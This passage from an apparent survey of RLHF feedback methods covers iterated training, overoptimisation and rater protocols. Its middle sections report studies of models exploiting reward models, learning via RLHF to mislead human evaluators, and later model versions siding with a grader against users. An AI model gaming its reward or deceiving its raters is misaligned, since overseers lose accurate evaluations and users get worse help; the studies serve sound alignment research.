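Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF to see whether overoptimisation goes away. They replaced the raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The reward models they trained had only 70 million parameters, so they could learn the larger model's preferences only imperfectly. Because the true score was always available, the researchers could see exactly when the smaller models' scores diverged from it.

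Repeating the rounds of comparisons and training improved the results. In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed and turned negative as the chat model moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, all the methods of combining old and new comparisons avoided this collapse when each round restarted from the original chat model. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

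Keeping every comparison from earlier rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the model was training on four batches instead of one. When Wolf and colleagues held the amount of data constant by sampling from all the batches, the result was only slightly better than using the newest batch alone.

Restarting the chat model from its original version in each round was also safer than continuing from the latest one. A model that had learned to exploit the first reward model often kept that behaviour in later rounds. Runs that continued from the latest model overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting also discards useful training, but Wolf and colleagues found no method that did better overall.

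### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They worry that the chat model's outputs become the reward model's next training data, while ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed. Training therefore pushes the chat model towards outputs that score well now, even if they will distort the next reward model. They call the resulting spiral alignment collapse.

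In the next round, raters will see the bad outputs and mark them down, which fixes the problem if the reward model can learn the correction. A reward model that is too simple to represent what raters want may correct one error and create another, which the chat model then exploits. In the paper's small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple, and a larger one substantially improved ordinary iterated RLHF.

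Their proposed remedy changes the score that the chat model trains on. In a simplified form, the new score for an output $y$ is

$$r(y) - \gamma\,\bigl(r(y) - U(y)\bigr)\,s(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, $U(y)$ is the true value, $s(y)$ measures how strongly training on this output would change its own score, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose answer A scores 8 but is really worth 5, while answer B scores 7 and is worth 7. Ordinary training favours A. If $\gamma s$ is 0.5 for both, A's new score is 8 − 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, and B wins with 7.

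Nobody knows $U(y)$ before asking a rater, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested a practical version, which estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its last update. If retraining has just lowered the score for an output of this kind, the reward model was probably overrating it.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with a frozen copy of the same model standing in for the raters. Another AI model then compared the results with those of ordinary iterated RLHF on 817 questions designed to tempt models into false answers. The version that consulted the simulated rater won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The practical version, which a developer could use, won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties. They report a 2.9% probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least that large. This comes from a one-sided test, which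 counts only results in favour of their method, and the two-sided figure would be 5.7%, so the evidence for the practical version is weak.

These results conflict less with Wolf and colleagues' than they first appear to. In the Llama experiment, the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which limited what it could learn, and they continued training the chat model from its latest version each round. Continuing from the latest version also failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. A developer who keeps all the old comparisons, uses a capable reward model and restarts the chat model has less reason to expect collapse, though neither paper tested this with human raters.

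### A bias that comes with better answers

Another kind of failure can occur even when raters judge quality correctly. A comparison shows which answer is better, but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to contain an unwanted feature, such as praise for a particular brand, the reward model may learn to reward that feature too. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) use the title phrase for cases where the model in training influences the comparisons in this way, which it can do without intending to.

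To study the effect, Hahm and colleagues built a model whose better answers tended to contain a harmless keyword. An AI judge ranked the answers by quality. When two answers had similar content, it usually ranked the one without the keyword higher. But in the comparisons used for training, the answers with the keyword usually won because they were better. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%.

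A survey of human raters showed the same pattern in the comparisons. In 36% of pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 1.3%. People took part only in this check, and the AI judge supplied the training labels.

Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of iterated RLHF, keeping the old comparisons and restarting from the original model each time. In the second and third rounds, the keyword spread about as fast as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth round, and the fifth round suppressed most of the increase.

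The delay occurred because the best model from each early round used the keyword in almost every answer. When both answers in a new pair contain the keyword, the rater's choice doesn't show whether the keyword is good or bad. These pairs gradually diluted the misleading ones from the first round, so the reward model's preference for the keyword weakened. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the reward model had never learned to separate quality from the keyword.

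It is unknown whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and an unwanted feature. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link, so that answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the bias did not grow. This suggests that a developer who suspects a particular bias should add comparisons between equally good answers that differ in the suspected feature. Such comparisons only help with biases that someone has thought to look for.

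### When the raters approve of the error

A new round of judgements can correct a reward model that disagrees with the raters, but not an error that the raters share. The summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment may have been an early example of a shared error. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, yet raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

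Two explanations may both be partly right. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported. Some raters may also have treated copying as a sign of accuracy, because finding a sentence in the source is quicker than checking a paraphrase. Those raters would have rewarded copying again if asked for more judgements.

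Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Participants accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to newer models. The result still shows that a rising approval rate can mean that a model's mistakes have become harder to notice.

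A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader wants and provide it. This is difficult to detect because the grader, the user and the developer usually want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues separated these preferences by training models on artificial documents, which taught them that their grader rewards one kind of output while their users or developers want another. For example, a model might learn that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program and the user prefers another. Teaching it only the grader's preference would not be enough, because a helpful model might assume that the user shared it.

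The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The experiment did not use human raters or repeated rounds of judgement, so it doesn't show how often models trained by iterated RLHF behave this way. A developer could still run the test between rounds alongside measuring the approval rate, which can't distinguish a model that serves its users from one that serves only its grader.

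## Second verdicts after seeing other views

A developer can hold another round without a new model by showing raters something new, such as a colleague's opinion, and asking them to judge the same output again. The raters may then spot an error that a model has learned to make less noticeable, or they may simply adopt someone else's answer.

### What raters see before judging again

Suppose five raters each score an AI's summary of a contract from 1 to 5, and the developer wants a second verdict. Four common protocols differ in what the person giving that verdict sees beforehand.

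In the Delphi method, raters fill in private questionnaires, a coordinator anonymously reports the group's scores, their average or the arguments behind them, and everyone answers again. The mean or median usually becomes the group's answer. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) notes that anonymity may reduce social pressure. For example, a rater can't defer to the most senior colleague without knowing which score that colleague gave.

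In open discussion, raters know who holds which view and can question each other's reasons. They may have to reach a consensus, or each may give a separate final verdict. For *MiraMind* (2025), a test of how AI models reason about mental health, two evaluators first labelled 100 samples of reasoning separately. Their agreement ranged from 83% to 92%, depending on which quality they were judging, and they resolved their disagreements through discussion.

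In adjudication, the second verdict comes from a new person, a senior rater who sees the conflicting verdicts and decides. Some projects combine adjudication with discussion. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of AI replies to health misinformation, three doctoral students rated replies independently, then discussed their largest disagreements with a domain expert.

A developer can also show raters an AI's verdict with its reasons. This is cheap enough to do for every item, but all five raters then see the same verdict, so one mistake in it can mislead them all.

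### Shared evidence and copied errors

A second look is most useful when raters hold different evidence. Suppose a program has a bug, each of five raters has a 30% chance of finding it, and those who don't find it say that the program works. A majority vote catches the bug only if at least three raters find it, which happens 16% of the time. If a rater who finds the bug can demonstrate it to the others, only one rater needs to find it, and the chance of catching it rises to $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%.

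The result is different if raters see verdicts without evidence. In the earlier example, five independent raters were each right 70% of the time. Suppose four of them now see the first rater's verdict, and each copies it half the time, at random, and otherwise keeps their own.

| | Independent verdicts | Copying half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority is right | 84% | 73% |
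| All five agree | 17% | 42% |
| A unanimous panel is wrong | 1.4% | 13% |

The raters' errors are now correlated. When the first rater is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, even though no individual has become less accurate. The panel also agrees more often, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would prefer the worse protocol.

The same thing happens with average scores. If $n$ raters make errors of similar size with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is as precise as that of

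$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With five raters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7.

### Experiments with estimates

The best-known evidence against showing people each other's answers comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 people to make simple estimates. Some participants then saw the others' answers, either as an average or in full, and estimated again. Their answers moved closer together, but the average did not become more accurate.

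The abstract, quoted in MindBlog's *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"* (2011), describes two further effects. As the estimates converged, the truth ended up towards the edge of their range, making the range a worse guide to the answer for an outsider. Participants also became more confident without becoming more accurate as a group.

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* calls this surprising, because an earlier Delphi experiment had found that feedback improved accuracy, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. The findings may conflict partly because of what researchers measure. If two people guess 80 and 130 when the truth is 100, and both then move to 105, their errors fall from 20 and 30 to 5 each. But the average was already 105, so a developer who averages the answers gains no accuracy.

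Individual accuracy can also improve little after the first exchange. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed a proportion three times. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to write down estimates for eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

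The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Having a second try doesn't explain the improvement, because on the four questions nobody discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced the error by less than 3%.

Discussion made answers within each group more alike, as Lorenz and colleagues' results would suggest. But the groups moved in different directions, so their errors partly cancelled out. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower than when they took the same number of answers from whole groups. A developer who wants raters to discuss their answers should therefore use several small groups that don't communicate with each other, rather than one large meeting.

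People also seem to have exchanged reasons, not just numbers. Their agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants gave sharing arguments the highest rating as a contributor to their agreement, at 7.7 out of 10.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer another explanation for why such experiments disagree. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When the first estimates included a few wildly high ones, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. One absurd guess badly distorts a plain average, but a group that follows a randomly chosen member will usually follow someone with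 a more sensible guess. Without such extremes, equal influence worked better. Almaatouq and colleagues treat open discussion as giving some people extra influence, and Delphi as closer to equal influence.

That advantage of discussion probably matters less for AI outputs. Nobody can make a wild guess on a five-point scale or in a choice between two answers, so discussion would have to help by spreading evidence, as in the example of the bug.

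### Discussion of AI outputs

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a second round of judging AI outputs. Three experts judged whether each of three AI coding systems had met the 365 requirements in a set of 55 programming tasks. They first worked separately, for a total of 58 hours, and pairs of experts disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the verdicts. The three then debated until they agreed on every requirement, which took another 28.5 hours.

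Zhuge and colleagues used the agreed verdicts to estimate the error in the first round. The least accurate expert was wrong on 23.8% of the requirements for one system, while a majority vote of the three experts was wrong on 6.0%. Across the three systems, the majority vote differed from the final consensus on about 5% to 6% of requirements, or roughly 60 verdicts. That works out to almost half an hour of expert time for each majority verdict changed.

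These error rates assume that the consensus was right. The same three people produced it, and a group that tends to follow its majority will reach a consensus close to the majority vote whether or not that vote was correct. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that some error probably remained. To find out whether the debate corrected mistakes, they would have needed a separate check, such as a fourth expert who reviewed the roughly 60 changed verdicts without knowing which verdict in each pair came later.

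The questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did have correct answers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and non-experts judged which statement was true. In one condition, participants gave three verdicts: before reading the debate, after reading it, and after talking in groups of two to four for 3–10 minutes. A coordinator ran each discussion, and the groups did not have to agree.

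Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read the debate, although the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the group discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. The last two percentages correspond to 80 and 79 correct answers from 127 people, so the discussion had almost no net effect on accuracy. This may be because group members had just read a debate on the same question and had little other evidence to share.

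Carro and colleagues also regrouped the verdicts people gave before any discussion. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's stated confidence was right 65.3%. The weighted vote's accuracy was the highest for any protocol, but the percentages imply only 72 groups, so weighting added only two correct decisions. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since people who put theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

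Discussion seems to help more when people know different things. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, had 30 medical students answer 42 questions from a medical test, discuss them in threes and answer again. They report that accuracy rose for both the stronger and the weaker students. This isn't direct evidence about judging AI outputs, because the students were answering test questions.

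Their explanation is still useful, because a developer can check it before paying for a discussion. Talking should help when one person is unsure about exactly the items that another tends to get right. Suppose rater A is right on 90% of the items they feel sure about and 50% of the rest, and feels sure about 60% of items. A's overall accuracy is 74%. Rater B is right 70% of the time on both kinds of item. If A adopts B's answer whenever A feels unsure, their accuracy becomes

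$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.82$$

Eight points is the most they can gain by using A's confidence to choose between their first answers. If B were right only 45% of the time on the items A was unsure about, A would do better to ignore B. Pairs of AI models fitted this second pattern. After they talked, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.0%, but the better model's fell from 80.3% to 77.7%.

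Requiring raters to agree may make their verdicts less accurate. When Carro and colleagues gave three copies of one AI model different starting beliefs and made them reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels whose majority had started with the correct belief. People may behave differently, but a developer loses little by letting each rater give a separate final verdict.

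Preparation can improve a group's discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a Google DeepMind and MIT experiment with 1,173 people, some participants first used a chatbot that helped them think through their own views. Their groups then scored higher on an index of discussion quality than groups whose members had reflected without help or not at all. A higher score does not necessarily mean more accurate verdicts.

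### When the other view comes from an AI

An AI's verdict can supply evidence that every human rater lacks, but it can also influence what they look for. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could correct an AI after researching its answers. In their larger study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each possible answer, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and answered once more. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

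After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for participants who also received AI-written suggestions about what to research. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a rater who checks a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too. However, the experiment did not randomly assign anyone to do their research before seeing the AI's answer. Ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73%, but two of them scored close to 90%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored below 60%.

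Showing people an AI's arguments for both options before they question it is a smaller change that may help. In the other study, 192 people questioned an AI before giving their final answers, and half of them read such arguments first. That half was not significantly more accurate overall, but did better than the rest when the AI's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be tested again.

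*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how experts respond to deliberate errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had moved some AI scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were clear enough to use in the analysis.

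Where the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores based only on the experts' blind scores, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from practice or a second look.

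The experts recognised 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They seldom changed their own scores, doing so 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Their earlier blind scores may have protected them, since they could reject the AI's view by keeping those scores. A rater who saw the AI's score first would have no earlier score to keep, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

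Agreement between the experts also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Dong and colleagues count this as evidence that the AI helped experts judge more consistently. It did, but copying the same AI would have made the experts agree more even if the AI were wrong.

The AI did sometimes contribute something new. One video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, so asking them for more blind votes would not have exposed the mistake, but the AI flagged it.

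A developer can reserve this kind of evidence for disputes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a system at Meta, which checks conversations between businesses' AI agents and their customers. An AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, their label stands; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the AI's reasons.

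For one agent, the combined process was 82.1% accurate in judging whether the customer's task had been completed, compared with 75.6% for the AI judge alone and 67.9% for human reviewers alone. For another agent, the combined process was 81.7% accurate, and the AI and the humans were each 75.0% accurate. Luo and Gao give no margins of error and did not run a controlled trial. Because only disagreements go to the stronger reviewer, this stage also misses any error that the AI and the first reviewer share.

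### Changing the guidelines between rounds

Raters may also change their verdicts because they have a clearer idea of what they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people need criteria to start grading AI outputs, but the outputs they see change what they think the criteria should be. For instance, a rater might begin by checking summaries only for false statements, then read one that is true but leaves out the payment deadline. If the rater then starts to penalise omissions, they will judge later summaries more strictly than earlier ones.

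A developer can revise the written guidelines between rounds. For *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, two people labelled how the model's answers changed. One label, "no regression", was meant for cases where the original answer was already correct, but the annotators sometimes took it to mean that performance had not got worse. The researchers renamed it "already correct" and wrote three rules for settling the other disagreements. They published the agreement level from before this process because it showed how reliable the labelling scheme was without later discussion.

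At Meta, a dispute can lead to a correction for the rater, a change to the guidelines or a repair to the AI judge, depending on what caused it. Luo and Gao report that both the human reviewers and the AI judge improved over four and a half months, as measured by auditors' checks of their labels. They can't tell how much of this came from better guidelines, because training, new versions of the judge and changes in the audited sample overlapped.

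After ten more weeks with little change, the human labels fully matched the auditors' labels. Luo and Gao say this made the reviewers' accuracy impossible to measure, rather than showing it was perfect, because the audit no longer provided any information about them.

When a guideline changes, the developer should record which version each verdict followed and have raters rejudge at least a sample of the old outputs. Otherwise, a stricter rule can look like a decline in the model. A verdict that was correct under the old wording shouldn't count against the rater who gave it.

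### When the first verdict must come before anything else

Raters need to record a verdict before seeing any other view if the developer plans to count their reports as separate votes, average them as independent scores, or measure raters' agreement or individual accuracy. Once raters have seen each other's answers, nobody can reconstruct what they would have said alone, and asking them to remember is a poor substitute. Some payment methods also depend on comparing a rater's forecasts from before and after they see a peer's report.

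Raters should give their own verdict before seeing an AI's, partly because the AI's mistakes can affect the whole panel if everyone sees the same AI. The blind verdicts are then the only record of what people thought without it. The developer should also ask how confident raters are in their blind verdicts, which helps to identify the items on which another view might be useful. To find out whether the AI improves accuracy, some raters also need to judge again without seeing its verdict.

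On questions of taste, a rater's later change of mind doesn't make the first verdict false. A developer who wants to know how ordinary users will react should normally use the first verdict. A developer who wants a considered public view on a contested rule may prefer the second, but still needs the first to see whether a few persuasive people changed the result.

Raters can skip the blind verdict when the developer needs only one answer to a factual question and the evidence will settle it. For example, two engineers checking whether a program crashes may as well run it together. An adjudicator can also read both sides before deciding, as long as the developer doesn't count the decision as a third independent vote.

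## Judging several outputs or qualities at once

A developer can put several judgements into one question. If an AI model has summarised some news articles, for example, a rater could rank nine summaries of the same article, give one summary separate scores for accuracy, coverage and style, or score two summaries and then say which is better. They could also compare summaries of two different articles and say which does its job better.

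The main reason to ask for several judgements at once is that raters spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, to choose and also mark the passages they liked and disliked. But judgements made together can influence one another, so they usually provide less evidence than their number suggests.

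### Ranking several outputs to one prompt

When a rater ranks K outputs, the developer can work out which output the rater prefers in every possible pair. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt for InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

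These 36 comparisons are not independent evidence, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to order nine outputs, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits of information, about as much as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers.

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset to train the reward model. The model overfitted after a single pass, learning details of the training examples that did not help with new ones. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so one pass could adjust the model to the same text eight times.

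They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one ranking together in the same training batch. The reward model scores each of the nine outputs once, and the loss is the average over all 36 pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{36}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})}}$$

The averaging stops a ranking of nine outputs from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. It also takes less computation, and the reward model predicted unseen comparisons much better with it. But if the rater misread an output, the model still learns from the mistake.

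Ranking many outputs at once is easier when the outputs are short. In the E2E NLG Challenge, a contest between systems that turn structured data into short descriptions, crowd workers compared five outputs at a time. The organisers collected 2,979 rankings of overall quality, which yield 29,790 pairwise comparisons (*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, 2018). In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed raters only two outputs at a time because they expected five full answers to overload the raters, though they didn't test this.

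### Scoring one output on several qualities

An overall score doesn't show what the rater cared about. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers to score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A developer who trained only on the overall scores would unintentionally give factual accuracy little weight.

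Asking about each quality separately helps only if raters can judge each one independently. Often they can't, because of the halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes as an overall impression affecting the scores for particular qualities. To test for it, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but there was no reason for them to contain more false statements than usual, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request. Raters still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. The raters were paying attention, since they rated the misplaced answer below the other one more than 97% of the time.

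Tone had a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either confidently or cautiously, then checked some of the answers themselves. They found factual errors in 24.6% of the confident answers, but crowd workers who were asked specifically about factuality reported errors in only 2.2%. For cautious answers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. They checked only 300 outputs across all the writing styles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap for confident answers is very large.

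One remedy is to have workers score each quality in a separate task. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) collected scores for 100 outputs from each of three text-generating systems. When workers scored all the qualities together on a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and overall quality was 0.54. When workers scored them in separate tasks, it was −0.01. Agreement between workers about overall quality also rose, from 0.02 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement.

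This may exaggerate the halo effect. Workers who judged naturalness separately did not see the data that the text was meant to describe, so separating the tasks was not the only change. Workers also agreed little about naturalness in either version (0.07 and 0.12), and noisy scores correlate weakly with everything. Separate tasks don't always lower correlations. The correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54, as one would expect if informative texts are better.

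Even two questions can interfere with each other. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to different versions of a task in which they judged whether tweets were offensive and whether they contained hate speech. With both options on one screen, people marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. With a separate screen for each question, starting with hate speech, they marked 58.8% as offensive and 29.6% as hate speech. Perhaps people who had ticked one box on the shared screen felt they had finished with the tweet. Nobody knows the correct percentages, so the experiment can't show which version was more accurate. But a developer who changes the screen between rounds could mistake the effect for a change in the model.

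The order of questions also affects scores. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters to check for errors before giving an overall score, the score became more closely related to those errors. This order is useful if the developer wants raters to apply its criteria, but it distorts the results if the developer wants to know what raters would care about on their own.

### Giving scores and a preference together

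Two answers that both score 3 out of 5 may not be equally good, and a comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough to use. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both scores and comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For each prompt, raters scored two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could not declare a tie, but could say that neither answer was valid.

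When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than scores do, but chance could account for much of the 45.5%. Three to five raters judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts. If four raters guess between the two "slightly better" options, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, which the method records as a preference. With three raters, this happens 25% of the time.

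Agreement on the raw preferences was moderate, at 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers excluded outlying verdicts, pairs with widely spread verdicts and pairs with no clear winner. Removing disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so the second figure is weak evidence of how reliable the raters were.

The more useful test is how well each kind of data trains a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 cases in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

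| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength counts a "much better" verdict three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With that weighting, preferences did about as well as helpfulness scores, and the 0.3-point gap between them amounts to only about nine test cases. Using both kinds of data, one after the other, did best, and a further adjustment raised the result to 94.1. Adding scores for the other four qualities did not help on this test, although they could still help a developer find out what is wrong with an answer.

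Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether comparing answers is more reliable than scoring them individually, as developers often assume. They used 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, each with two answers. Thirty-three computer science students scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the answers in pairs, with two students judging each item. Agreement was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons, so comparing answers did not make the students more consistent with each other.

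In the two formats, the same student's scores and direct comparison implied the same verdict (A, B or no preference) in only 60% of cases. In another 28%, one format gave a tie and the other did not, and in the remaining 12% the student favoured opposite answers. The items on which students disagreed strongly also mostly differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But they never repeated the same format, so some of the mismatch may be the ordinary inconsistency of people answering a question twice.

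Seeing two outputs together can still make raters more even-handed. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in the same machine translations both one at a time and side by side. When they saw one translation at a time, they often flagged an error in one system's translation and overlooked the same error in another's. They marked such shared errors consistently 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw the translations side by side, these rates rose to 68% and 79%.

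Translators also agreed more about which translation was better when they saw both and marked the errors. For English to German, agreement was 0.36, compared with 0.23 when they marked one translation at a time and 0.24 when they only chose the better translation. Choosing without marking errors cost about a third less than marking one translation at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing this way is harder than it looks because the rater has to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities all at once.

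### Comparing answers to different prompts

Ordinary comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can't learn from them how answers to different prompts compare. Suppose the two answers to prompt 1 have rewards of 1 and 2, and the two answers to prompt 2 have rewards of 4 and 5. Comparisons within each prompt reveal a difference of 1 in both cases, but not that both answers to prompt 2 are better than either answer to prompt 1. To find that out, the developer has to ask raters to compare answers across prompts.

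Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, use the term "joint preferences" for judgements in which raters see two prompts, each with one answer, and say which answer serves its own prompt better. In one example, one answer suggests a bath for a dog that keeps scratching, and the other says it can't provide a chilli recipe. Both had lost ordinary comparisons with another answer to the same prompt, but the rater preferred the first because it at least attempted to help.

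The researchers collected 2,000 human comparisons, some between answers to the same prompt and some between answers to different prompts, and many more from ChatGPT. When both answers had previously won, or both had lost, the judges expressed a preference 71% of the time. When one answer had won and the other had lost, the earlier winner did not win in 48% of cases, including 19% in which the earlier loser won. The judges may still have been consistent, because in the example with rewards from 1 to 5, the loser from prompt 2 should beat the winner from prompt 1.

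Chat models trained on both kinds of preference did better than models trained only on ordinary comparisons, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. The models trained on both kinds also had twice as much preference data, but their advantage on summaries was still 4.2 points when Bansal and colleagues held the total constant. ChatGPT both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so it is unclear whether people would see the same improvement.

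Joint preferences, which compare answers to different prompts, can be harder for people to give than preferences between answers to the same prompt. Two human raters agreed 62% of the time across prompts and 69% within one on summaries, and 68.8% and 70.1% on dialogue. If one prompt asks how to cook fried rice and the other how to steal a neighbour's wifi, the rater may judge the requests instead of the answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest pairing only similar prompts.

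### How fine the scale should be

A five-point scale lets raters give more detail than a yes-or-no question, but the developer benefits only if its aggregation rule uses that detail. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They then tried to predict how 19 of the workers had answered, using the answers of up to 18 others.

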